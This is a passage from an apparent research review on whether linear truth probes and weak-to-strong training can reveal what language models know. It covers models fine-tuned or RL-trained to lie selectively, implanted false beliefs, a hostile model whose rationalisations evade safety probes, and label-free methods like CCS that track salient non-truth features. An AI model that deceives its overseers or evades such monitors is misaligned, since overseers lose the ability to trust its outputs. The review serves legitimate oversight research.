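The average also combines datasets that are not equally informative. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) retrained Mistral 7B and the newer Llama 3.1 8B on modified versions of the datasets. In the school science set, more than 99% of the easy statements were true and more than 99% of the hard ones were false. The city population set was similarly imbalanced. A probe trained on such easy statements sees almost no false ones, so it can hardly learn what distinguishes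 them, and an AUROC on the hard statements would depend on a handful of true ones. If the original quarters were as imbalanced, the scores on these two datasets mean little.

Llama never learned to behave differently for Bob on school science, hemispheres or authors, and Mistral never learned to on modular addition or authors. In these cases there is hardly any gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, so the share of it that a probe recovers is not meaningful. Johnston and colleagues left these combinations out of their results. They mainly studied a different tool, which flags unusual internal states, so they did not repeat the test of transfer from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones.

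### The ambiguity in newer models

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reduces the problem to a game about a single bit. The system prompt gives the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for that value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting which letter comes next.

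In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1.5 for lying to a rival and a penalty of 2 for telling a rival the truth. The trained model always lied to rivals. A probe fitted on ally trials and applied to rival trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer over three training runs.

Such a score could suggest that training had erased or hidden the truth. But a probe with an AUROC of 0.006 ranks the statements almost perfectly, only backwards. In this game the prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth. Swapping the labels turns every correctly ordered pair into a wrongly ordered one, which gives

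AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

The supposed truth probe is therefore an excellent detector of the prescribed answer, with an AUROC of 0.994. When Jayabahu fitted a probe on both ally and rival trials, with truth as the label, it scored 1.000 at the same layer, so the true bit was still there. (The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of mixing them.)

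The pattern across layers matches what Mallen and colleagues found. In one of the three runs, the ally-fitted probe worked through the early and middle layers, fell to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42, and scored 0.000 from layer 29 onwards. Models from the Llama and Qwen families showed the same reversal once they lied reliably. Two other models, which gave every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, did not show it, and their final-layer probes scored 0.815 and 0.969.

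The reversal is so extreme partly because of the game's design. The floor of 0.53 in the earlier study suggests that Bob's answers were nearly unrelated to the truth across all the datasets. A probe that followed them would score around 0.5 and look uninformative, while the same mistake in Jayabahu's game gives a score near 0.

The prompt in this game contains the bit, so a probe might only be reading a stored copy of it. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model has to infer the bit. For example, the prompt states that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the bit is 1 if the first holds fewer. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe fitted on both ally and rival trials stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. In a smaller repeat of the experiment, the probe fitted only on ally trials scored between 0.374 and 0.551 at every layer sampled.

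That weakens the case for using middle layers. The advice works if the model computes what is true well before it computes what to say, and a harder inference may leave no layer in between. But the evidence is thin. The model in the repeat run answered only 73% of the allies' questions correctly and deceived rivals only 55% of the time, and the layers Jayabahu sampled were up to eight apart. Attempts to train a model by reinforcement learning to lie selectively about an inferred bit all failed.

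Mixing truthful and untruthful cases removes the ambiguity, but only if the overseer has labelled examples of both. People can label any wrong answers the model gives to easy questions and add them to the source cases, but they will have no such examples if the model answers wrongly only when nobody can check.

### Changing the prompt

Johnston and colleagues suspected that using only the names "Alice" and "Bob" made their detection task too easy, so they replaced each with a set of 16 names. Their detector of unusual states then did worse on most datasets, often much worse. A truth probe is less exposed to this shortcut, because one fitted only on Alice's questions has no variation in names to learn from. But a probe that works with one untruthful name in one position may not work with other cues.

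Jayabahu changed only the instruction, giving Llama-3.1-8B 15 different ones about how to treat rivals, from a hint to consider whether revealing the value is wise to an order to always lie. New ally probes fitted for each instruction had AUROCs on rival trials ranging from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted under one instruction and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 under the other 14. Under one of those 14, the new probe scored 0.080 and the old one 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so accuracy on ally trials could not be used to tell which probe would work on rival trials.

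Keeping an old probe is not always safer than fitting a new one. Jayabahu took probes fitted on both kinds of trial, where the prompt stated the bit, and applied them to a model that had to infer the bit. The old probes' AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes fitted on the new task reached 1.000.

Asking the model to judge a statement can also change the direction a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were almost at right angles. But adding the question made probes fitted on arithmetic work better on simple facts, so changing the prompt can help transfer as well as hurt it.

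### Errors that come from elsewhere

A quirky model learns to answer wrongly as an exception, only when the prompt contains one name. It must still answer correctly when the prompt contains the other name, so training preserves the information that the probe is supposed to find. Real models may be wrong for other reasons.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to change what a model treats as fact. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as articles and textbook passages, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents all supported one false claim, for example that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). For most claims, a truth probe fitted on general-knowledge questions then classified the implanted falsehood as true and the fact it had replaced as false. The main exceptions were claims that contradicted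 basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity.

The probe may still have described the model correctly, since the model repeated the false claims under questioning and used them in related tasks. But an overseer who wants to know about cakes would get the wrong answer. More worryingly, the same paper finds that a persuasive system prompt could also reverse the probe's verdicts, even though the model often abandoned those claims when challenged. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports a related limit. Its probes detected a model trained to give openly hostile responses but missed one trained to rationalise the same hostility as protective.

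Prompting alone can create the ambiguity between truth and output. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play characters who deny plain facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They used the answers to test eight probes from earlier work. Many failed, especially when the true and the false answer both appeared under the same character's instructions, so the probe could not use the prompt to tell them apart.

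To find out what the probes tracked instead, the researchers built tests in which truth conflicts with another property they might track. In one test, the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the researchers compare "(13)", which is true but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is false but follows the instruction. Another test uses worked examples to make the false answer more likely, and a third gives the character a private false belief. Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe passed all three after training on elementary facts that included answers in conflict with the instructions. This result supports the same remedy as Jayabahu's mixed trials, but in larger models and with answers written as free-form sentences.

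A probe may add little when a model is not answering deceptively. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compares probes with the margin between the scores a model assigns to YES and NO before it answers. On a task with exact labels, the margin had an AUROC of 0.887 to 0.980. A probe improved on it by 0.076 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.008 in one with 8 billion. The margin ranked statements better than the models' yes-or-no answers suggested, because the threshold between YES and NO was misplaced. Moving it raised accuracy from 50% to 81% in the smallest model. Moving the threshold would not correct Bob's answers, because his errors put the statements in the wrong order. Quirky models therefore test probes where they can help most, so the results can't be taken as the typical gain over asking the model.

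### Hard questions the model could still answer

The ceiling was 0.87, so the models could answer most of Bob's hard questions. The experiment needed this, but it therefore largely assumes the first premise of the argument for reuse and tests the second and third.

The models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters. In their version, Johnston and colleagues limited only the probe to easy questions. They fine-tuned the model on questions of every difficulty, so it saw correct answers to hard questions under Alice's name. This is an important difference from the real case, where nobody can answer the hard questions and so nobody can train a model on the correct answers. Without that training, the model may be less likely to represent the truth about hard questions in the same way.

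Poulis and colleagues tested difficulty without this preparation by increasing the number of steps needed to check a statement. The easier task is to determine whether exactly two of two listed cities are in France, which a model can do by checking each city separately. The harder task lists five cities and requires counting. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted on the two-city statements had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city ones. A probe fitted on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the truth was at least partly available at that layer. The easy probe's gain over chance was therefore (0.57 − 0.5) / (0.82 − 0.5), or about 22%, of the gain from the probe fitted on five-city statements. Probes fitted on arithmetic with one operation also did worse on two operations and worse still on three.

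The 22% and the earlier 75% come from different tasks with different floors and ceilings, so the difference between them isn't meaningful. Longer lists also make longer statements, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out that length was part of the cause. But adding digits to a sum mostly means repeating the same steps, while going from two cities to five requires a different procedure, so there is less reason to expect a probe trained on the shorter lists to work on the longer ones.

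## Error-prone labels on hard cases compared with correct labels on easy ones

An overseer who doubts that a probe fitted on easy cases will work on hard ones can instead label the hard cases as well as she can and fit the probe on those labels. Some of them will be wrong, unlike the labels on easy cases, but they come from the kind of case she wants to oversee.

Researchers study error-prone labels on hard cases mainly through weak-to-strong generalization, in which a small model stands in for the overseer and a larger model trains on its labels. The researchers also have the correct labels, so they can see which of the small model's mistakes the larger model learns.

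### Learning from a weaker model

Burns and colleagues introduced the experiment in December 2023, using models from the GPT-4 family. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on gold labels for half of a dataset, and have it label the other half.
2. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on gold labels, to find out how well it could have done.

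A student that repeated all the teacher's answers, mistakes included, would have a performance gap recovered of 0.

Almost every student outperformed its teacher, but the margins varied widely. On 22 language datasets, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with the weakest teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest teachers and more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer, the task most like the one developers face when they train a model on human judgements.

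Burns and colleagues could often improve on this by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median recovery on the language datasets rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term helped little or did harm when the two models were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even when trained on correct labels.

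### The same experiment with probes

Fine-tuning changes the student's internal states, whereas training a probe leaves them fixed. Burns and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with both models frozen. They fitted a linear classifier to the teacher's states using gold labels, and another to the student's states using the first classifier's predictions as labels. Accuracy was lower than with fine-tuning, but the trends were similar. So a probe can also be more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

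They also tried this on images. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs, and the researchers fitted a probe to those labels using the frozen states of DINO, a model that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the probe 64.2%, and a probe fitted with gold labels 74.9%. The gap recovered is

(64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 42%

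One objection to the language experiments is that the larger models' original training data probably included answers to similar questions. That objection doesn't apply to this result, because DINO was trained without class labels.

Another of their experiments suggests that fine-tuning a model on faulty labels can make correct answers easier to read from its internal states. On a subset of the language datasets, a probe fitted with gold labels to the large model's final states had an average accuracy of 72%, and fine-tuning the whole model on gold labels gave 82%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the teacher's faulty labels and then fitted a probe with gold labels, the probe reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap. The drawback for oversight is that the faulty labels have altered the model the probe reads, so it may no longer represent things as the original did.

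### When a student copies mistakes

A small example shows why students copy some mistakes and not others. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first is 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, and the second is 1 if it sounds convincing and −1 if it doesn't. All four combinations are equally common. Two people label the statements, and each gets a quarter of them wrong.

Anna makes random labeling errors. Three quarters of the statements she labels true are true, so their states average (0.5, 0), and those she labels false average (−0.5, 0). The difference in means is (1, 0). Correct labels would give (2, 0), which is longer but points in the same direction, so a probe fitted on Anna's labels classifies every statement correctly.

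Ben labels every convincing falsehood true and makes no other mistakes. The statements he labels true have the states (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with mean (1/3, 1/3), and those he labels false all have the state (−1, −1). The difference in means is (4/3, 4/3), and the threshold halfway between the scores of the two means is −8/9. A convincing falsehood scores 0, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies it as true and repeats all of Ben's mistakes.

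A student can copy a systematic mistake only if its representations include whatever the mistake depends on. If the states did not contain the second number, the means would be 1/3 and −1, and the probe would classify every statement correctly despite the errors in Ben's labels.

Burns and colleagues found the same contrast in real internal states. They took one model's states for a set of science questions and used probes that received only the first few numbers of each state as teachers. The student probes received every number, so they could reproduce any teacher exactly, and they hardly improved on their teachers. The researchers then randomly flipped gold labels until the set was only as accurate as the teachers' labels. Students trained on this set were substantially more accurate than its labels.

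An even harsher test included the teacher's label in the prompt, so that the student could simply copy it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the added confidence term, it fell from around 80% to about 5%.

These results suggest that the main experiment is an optimistic model of human oversight. Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, apparently because a small model's mistakes are hard to predict. But a model that has learned from human writing can probably predict human judgements well, including wrong ones. Burns and colleagues list this among the main differences between their experiment and the situation it is meant to imitate.

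### A formula for the inherited error

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn the idea that students inherit only what they can represent into a theorem. They assume that both models keep their representations fixed and learn only a linear output on top, as a probe does, by minimising squared error with a penalty on large weights. They also assume that each model's representations divide into a principal part, which the training sample captures reliably, and a remainder with little influence on new cases. Then, with high probability,

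PredGap = ‖P_s (I − P_w) y / √n‖² ± o(1)

PredGap is the average squared difference, on new cases, between the predictions of the student and those of the same model trained on gold labels. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- y is the list of gold labels for the n cases that the teacher labels.
- P_w keeps the part of such a list that the teacher can express with its principal representations. I leaves a list unchanged, so I − P_w keeps what the teacher cannot express, which is the source of its mistakes.
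- P_s keeps the part of those mistakes that the student can express.
- o(1) is an error that shrinks to nothing as the amount of data grows.

In words, the student falls short of its potential by the part of the truth that the teacher cannot learn and the student can.

In their worked example, the quantity to predict has variance 1, and the teacher sees only a noisy version of it. The teacher's labels equal 0.6 times the true value plus noise with variance 0.24, so its squared error is 0.4² + 0.24 = 0.40. The student has the true value as one of its numbers and learns to predict 0.6 times that value, so it inherits only 0.4² = 0.16 of that error, even though it reproduces the teacher's labels almost perfectly on the training cases, noise included. The inherited error wouldn't affect how cases are ranked, because multiplying every score by 0.6 leaves their order, and hence the AUROC, unchanged.

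The gold labels enter the formula only through y, so the size of P_s (I − P_w) can be used to bound the gap from above without any labels. Xue and colleagues tested this measure on five language tasks with 52 language models, keeping the student fixed and varying the teacher. It correlated strongly with the student's error, even when they fine-tuned whole models, which the theorem does not cover. Someone with several possible teachers could use it to choose between them, but the teacher it ranks highest may still not be good enough.

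Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that unlabelled data cannot in general reveal whether a student is more accurate than the teacher whose labels it was trained on. They construct two worlds that unlabelled data cannot tell apart, because the inputs, the teacher's labels and the trained student are the same and only the truth differs. The student's squared error is higher than the teacher's in one world (4.25 against 3.25) and lower in the other (8.25 against 11.25).

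The two papers are compatible because Xue and colleagues know how their teachers learned. When a teacher fits a linear output to its own representations using gold labels, those representations largely determine its mistakes. Li and Cai confirm that knowing the teacher's training rule reduces what remains unknown. We have no such rule for human experts, so the label-free measure is harder to justify for them.

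### What the student has to bring

These formulas take the student's representations as given. Two papers from May 2026 find that the student's advantage comes from what it learned before seeing any of the teacher's labels.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a setting where each task depends on one direction, and the student model's earlier training has identified a small subspace containing that direction but not the direction itself. They prove that training on a weak teacher's outputs turns the student's weights towards the right direction, and that the number of training steps depends on the size of the subspace rather than on the much larger space of all inputs. This fits the observation that faulty labels made the truth easier for a probe to read, since the labels only have to select something the student has already nearly learned.

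The proof covers two-layer networks with a nearly correct teacher and inputs that lie almost entirely in the relevant subspace. The experiments use synthetic data. Awano and Suzuki also show that their method preserves what the student has learned about other tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can erase it. But their comparison changes the inputs as well as the labels, so it does not show that a weak teacher's labels are better than gold ones. Their theorem also assumes that the student has the subspace, so it can't support the premise that a model represents the truth on hard cases.

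Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how this advantage develops in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They took 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved during pre-training, and fitted a linear output to each frozen snapshot to judge which of two replies is more helpful or less harmful. The training labels came from a teacher model with about a billion parameters. The earliest snapshots, such as the first 15 of Pythia, were no more accurate than the teacher. Later snapshots were more accurate than the teacher, and then their accuracy levelled off.

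A linear probe's accuracy at reading the property from a snapshot predicted that snapshot's success better than how well the model predicted text, the usual measure of training progress. In one setting, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in success. This is partly expected, since the student was also a linear classifier on the same frozen states. Still, it suggests a practical check, because weak labels are unlikely to help if a probe fitted with gold labels cannot read the property well. However, the check needs gold labels, which are not available for the hard cases.

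Confidence can pass from teacher to student as well. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 80% are true. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that for yes-or-no questions the calibration errors of student and teacher differ by at most

√(1 − e^(−d))

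where d is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. If d is 0.01, the calibration errors are within 0.1 of each other. A student that closely imitates an overconfident teacher will therefore be overconfident too, and an overseer can't count on middling scores to warn her about doubtful cases. The same paper shows that a student can improve on its teacher only to the extent that it disagrees with it, although training rewards agreement.

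### Passing on a direction instead of labels

Researchers can also transfer a direction from a small model to a larger one. The two models' internal states usually have different lengths, and their numbers mean different things, so researchers run both models on the same texts and fit a linear map from one set of states to the other. They then apply the map to a steering vector or probe from the small model.

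Vectors from a small language model can steer a larger one. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, used vectors from a model with half a billion parameters to steer one with 7 billion, and found that a map fitted on texts about one concept can also transfer vectors for another. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, transferred steering vectors from a smaller to a larger Gemma model. *VERS* (2026) tested the largest models, and found that a direction from a model with 1.7 billion parameters still had its effect in related models with up to 235 billion, although its strength had to be tuned for each model.

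Probes may transfer between models better than steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, mapped both between three models from different families. Probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, and steering vectors kept a smaller share than probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. But the three models were of similar size and the texts were of the same kind throughout, so the experiments varied the model but not the difficulty of the questions. If the small model's direction tracks what sounds convincing rather than what is true, an accurate mapping will transfer that error too.

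### Choosing between the two kinds of label

The kind of mistake matters more than the number of mistakes. Random mistakes on hard cases do little harm if there are enough labels. Error-prone hard labels are then the better choice, because they can teach a probe about things that easy cases never involve, such as the counting needed for a list of five cities. Systematic mistakes are much more dangerous, especially if a model can predict them. An overseer who often believes convincing falsehoods would do better to label only the questions she can answer. Even random mistakes can make easy labels the better choice, as Hase and colleagues found when they compared easy labels with noisier hard ones.

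Adding more correct labels on easy cases doesn't settle whether a student learns the direct translator or the human simulator, but adding more of a person's faulty labels on hard cases will push a capable student towards the human simulator.

Neither kind of label is reliable when the gap is large, whether between easy and hard problems or between a weak teacher and a stronger student. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Models trained on labels from much weaker chess models also sometimes did worse than without fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues also tried using weak labels in stages, where a small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught the next. This clearly helped in chess, but it helped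 little on the language tasks and not at all in predicting people's preferences.

A simple compromise is to keep only the labels the teacher is most confident in, which discards most of the hard cases along with the doubtful labels. Burns and colleagues tried keeping the most confident 5–20%. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but no longer helped once accuracy reached 70–80%.

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) study a learner that has both kinds of label, correct ones from a source and faulty ones from the target. In their model, an answer depends on a hidden concept, such as whether to answer as an expert or as a layperson, and source and target differ in how often each concept applies. They prove that the learner needs both sets of labels to find the right answers. But training on the two together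 fails, however much data the learner has, because it settles on a compromise between two biased datasets.

Label refinement also fails in Somerstep and colleagues' model. In this method, the strong model is shown some of the teacher's answers and writes new labels, in the hope that it will infer which concept the teacher intended. The strong model never fully rules out the wrong concept, so some of the new labels still follow it. Somerstep and colleagues describe an idealised procedure that converges on the right answers, but they say it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Their source and target also contain the same questions and differ only in how to answer them, so the result does not apply directly to easy and hard questions.

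Li and Cai are more optimistic about adding a few gold labels to many faulty ones. They show that the combination can beat any method that uses the gold labels alone, if gold labels are scarce relative to the task's complexity and the best mixture of teachers captures most of the truth. But their gold labels come from the same cases the student has to judge, and an overseer may have no correct labels for those.

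The experiment closest to her position would change the second step of the procedure that raised probe accuracy from 72% to 78%. She would fine-tune the model on error-prone labels for hard cases, then fit the probe with gold labels from easy cases only. Burns and colleagues fitted theirs with gold labels from the full datasets, so their result doesn't show whether accuracy would still improve with gold labels from easy cases alone.

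## When easy examples teach the probe something other than truth

Even when every label is correct, a probe can learn a property other than truth, as in the example of Beijing and China. If that property varies much more than truth does, the probe can rank false statements above true ones on hard cases.

Suppose each internal state has two numbers. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second measures familiarity, meaning how closely the statement resembles text the model has seen before. People write down easy truths far more often than easy falsehoods, so let every easy true statement have the state (1, 3) and every easy false one (−1, −3). The difference in means is

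(1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6)

and the probe scores the true statements at 20 and the false ones at −20. Hard cases need not follow this pattern. A true claim can sound odd (a day on Venus lasts longer than a year there), and a false one can sound familiar (people use only a tenth of their brains). Give a hard, odd-sounding truth the state (1, −1) and a hard, familiar-sounding falsehood the state (−1, 1):

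odd-sounding truth: 2 × 1 + 6 × (−1) = −4

familiar-sounding falsehood: 2 × (−1) + 6 × 1 = 4

The probe gets both wrong. Its AUROC is 1 on the easy cases and 0 on the hard ones, even though the model represents truth the same way in all of them. So in this example the first two premises of the argument for reuse hold, but the third, that easy examples single out truth, fails.

The reversal happens because familiarity varies much more than truth. If the easy states were (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), the direction would be (2, 1), and the probe would correctly score the odd-sounding truth at 1 and the familiar-sounding falsehood at −1. A property that accounts for much of the variation in the internal states, as familiarity does in the first version, is called a salient feature.

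Exceptions among the easy cases would also help. Suppose a share p of the easy truths sound odd, at (1, −3), and the same share of the easy falsehoods sound familiar, at (−1, 3). The difference in means becomes (2, 6 − 12p), and the hard, odd-sounding truth scores 12p − 4. The probe classifies it correctly only if more than a third of the easy cases are exceptions. Logistic regression works with far fewer. When a straight boundary can separate the source cases perfectly, it converges to the boundary with the widest margin, as Marks and Tegmark note. Here a single odd-sounding easy truth is enough to make that boundary depend on truth alone. With no exceptions, logistic regression gives the same bad direction as the difference in means.

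### Familiarity in real models

Models do represent something like familiarity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in a model's internal representations that indicate whether it recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film, and can recall facts about it. Steering along these directions could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about ones it didn't. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates familiarity from the probabilities that models give to each word, and finds that true statements are on average more familiar than false ones.

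The link between truth and probable wording can also reverse. For plain statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the probability Llama-2-70B assigned to the text. For negated statements, the correlation was −0.63, because the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. They also fitted probes to likely and unlikely nonfactual text. These probes could sort true from false Spanish translations, where the correlation was 0.95, but did worse than chance where the correlation was negative. Probes fitted on facts generalized better, so they were not just measuring how probable the text was.

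Odd wording may also weaken the model's representation of truth itself. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, unusual word order or translation. The less an altered statement resembled the model's training text, the harder it was for a probe to separate true from false. They trained and tested their probes on text altered in the same way, so a mismatch between source and target cases cannot explain the decline. In the toy example, the odd-sounding truth might have the state (0.2, −1) instead of (1, −1), and better source cases would not restore the first coordinate to 1.

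### Contrast-consistent search

An overseer could try to avoid misleading easy cases by fitting a probe directly to the hard ones, without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method for this, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be correct, which holds even when nobody knows the answer.

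The method starts with contrast pairs, after subtracting the average "Yes" state and the average "No" state. A linear probe turns each remaining state into a probability that the text is true, giving p(Yes) and p(No) for every question. Training then looks for the probe with the smallest average loss:

loss = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + [the smaller of p(Yes) and p(No)]²

The first part of the loss is low when the two probabilities are consistent, meaning they add up to about 1. The second is low when the probe is confident, meaning one of them is close to 0. If p(Yes) is 0.9 and p(No) is 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. A probe that always gives 0.5 is consistent but has a loss of 0.25 from the second part, while one that always gives 0 has no loss from the second part but a loss of 1 from the first. After training, the probe's answer is the average of p(Yes) and 1 − p(No), here 0.85,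 which means "Yes".

The loss does not determine whether a high probability from the probe means true or false. Swapping the two probabilities in the example leaves the loss at 0.05 but changes the answer to "No". For their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate, which requires a little information from the correct answers.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained on labels gave 83.7%. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to find the truth when the model's output was wrong, but the false answers may not have caused the drop. Correctly answered questions had much the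 same effect on the models, so the cause may have been the unusual prompt.

Burns and colleagues argue that CCS can find truth because few other features of a language model are likely to be consistent in this way. If they are right, CCS provides a reason to prefer truth to familiarity, which the easy labels in the toy example could not provide.

### Why consistency is not enough

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features other than truth minimize the loss just as well. A probe could track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. It would give p(Yes) = 1 and p(No) = 0 to questions with the property, and the reverse to the rest. The probe would be perfectly consistent, because the two probabilities always add up to 1, and perfectly confident, because one of them is always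 0. Its loss would therefore be 0, the lowest possible value.

Their second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any set of answers one might want, there is another probe with the same loss that gives those answers. It replaces both probabilities by one minus themselves on every question where the original probe gives a different answer. (This requires a small correction to the loss, so that it treats high and low probabilities alike.)

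The theorems show that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. Farquhar and his colleagues therefore tested which probes training finds. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review and asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether the review was positive. CCS and two other label-free methods did no better than chance at judging the reviews. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

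In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice about the review. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A third version never stated Alice's opinion of the text being classified, but included worked examples in which Alice classified texts correctly unless they were about companies, which Alice disliked. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on texts about companies while remaining accurate on everything else. The other methods remained accurate on texts about companies, so the result depends on the method as well as the prompt.

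These experiments do not show that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could predict the stated opinion just by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. Still, they expect later methods to have the same problem as CCS. Representing what different people believe helps a model predict human writing, and those beliefs are mostly consistent too, so adding more consistency conditions would not exclude them. Burns had suggested that there might be so few truth-like features that people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be far too many, with separate features for political groups, superstitions and famous people.

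Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all of these experiments. The states still contained the information about the review, and labels were enough to find it because "Banana" and Alice's opinion varied independently of the correct answer. An overseer with labels only for easy cases has no guarantee that whatever is salient in the hard cases also varies independently of the correct answer.

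### Number comparisons as the easy task

Canavan and colleagues compared probes fitted on labelled easy examples with methods that use no labels. Their easy examples were 1,980 comparisons from Marks and Tegmark, such as the false statement "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They used gold labels to fit a linear probe to these comparisons, then applied it unchanged to maths solutions, political claims, online comments and computer commands. The table shows the main methods they compared it with.

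| Method | Labels used | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | none | compares the probabilities the model gives to the two possible verdicts |
| Bootstrapped prompting | none | puts the model's own earlier verdicts in the prompt as examples, over several rounds |
| CCS | none | fits a probe to the hard cases with the two-part loss |
| PCA | none | uses the direction along which the differences within contrast pairs vary most |
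| Easy-to-hard probe | number comparisons | fits a probe to the easy cases only |
| Few-shot prompting (ceiling) | hard cases | puts correctly labelled hard examples in the prompt |
| Supervised probe (ceiling) | hard cases | fits a probe to the hard cases with gold labels |

Bootstrapped prompting is a substitute for a method that needs more compute, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). That method searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. All the models were versions of Llama 3.1 without training to follow instructions, and they had to judge each claim without writing out any reasoning.

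The comparison slightly favours the label-free probes. The researchers picked the layer where CCS did best on ordinary maths problems, and used correct answers to decide which end of each label-free direction meant "true".

Earlier tests of such methods had mostly used convenient data, in which truth was the most salient feature, true and false cases were equally common, and every question had an answer. Canavan and his colleagues built datasets that each lacked one of these properties.

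### Features more salient than truth

The first dataset uses GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model is given one correct and one incorrect solution to a problem and has to judge whether the one shown first is better. In the altered version, the prompt also includes a statement that a professor gave a particular answer, which matches one of the two solutions at random. This tests for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with somebody's stated view.

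Adding the professor's answer to the prompt lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on the 8-billion-parameter model. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. That is plausible, but the size of the drop is their only evidence, because they did not measure salience separately. Another possible explanation is that the model became less confident about which solution was correct, since a professor's word is usually good evidence. In that case, the output of a perfect truth probe would also have changed.

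The results on political claims are harder to explain away. Canavan and his colleagues asked the model whether statements from a fact-checking website were factually correct. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. Every method except ensembles of PCA probes produced scores that agreed more with the political label than with the factual one. On a set of online comments, even when the prompt asked only about sexual explicitness, most methods tracked toxicity about as well as explicitness or better.

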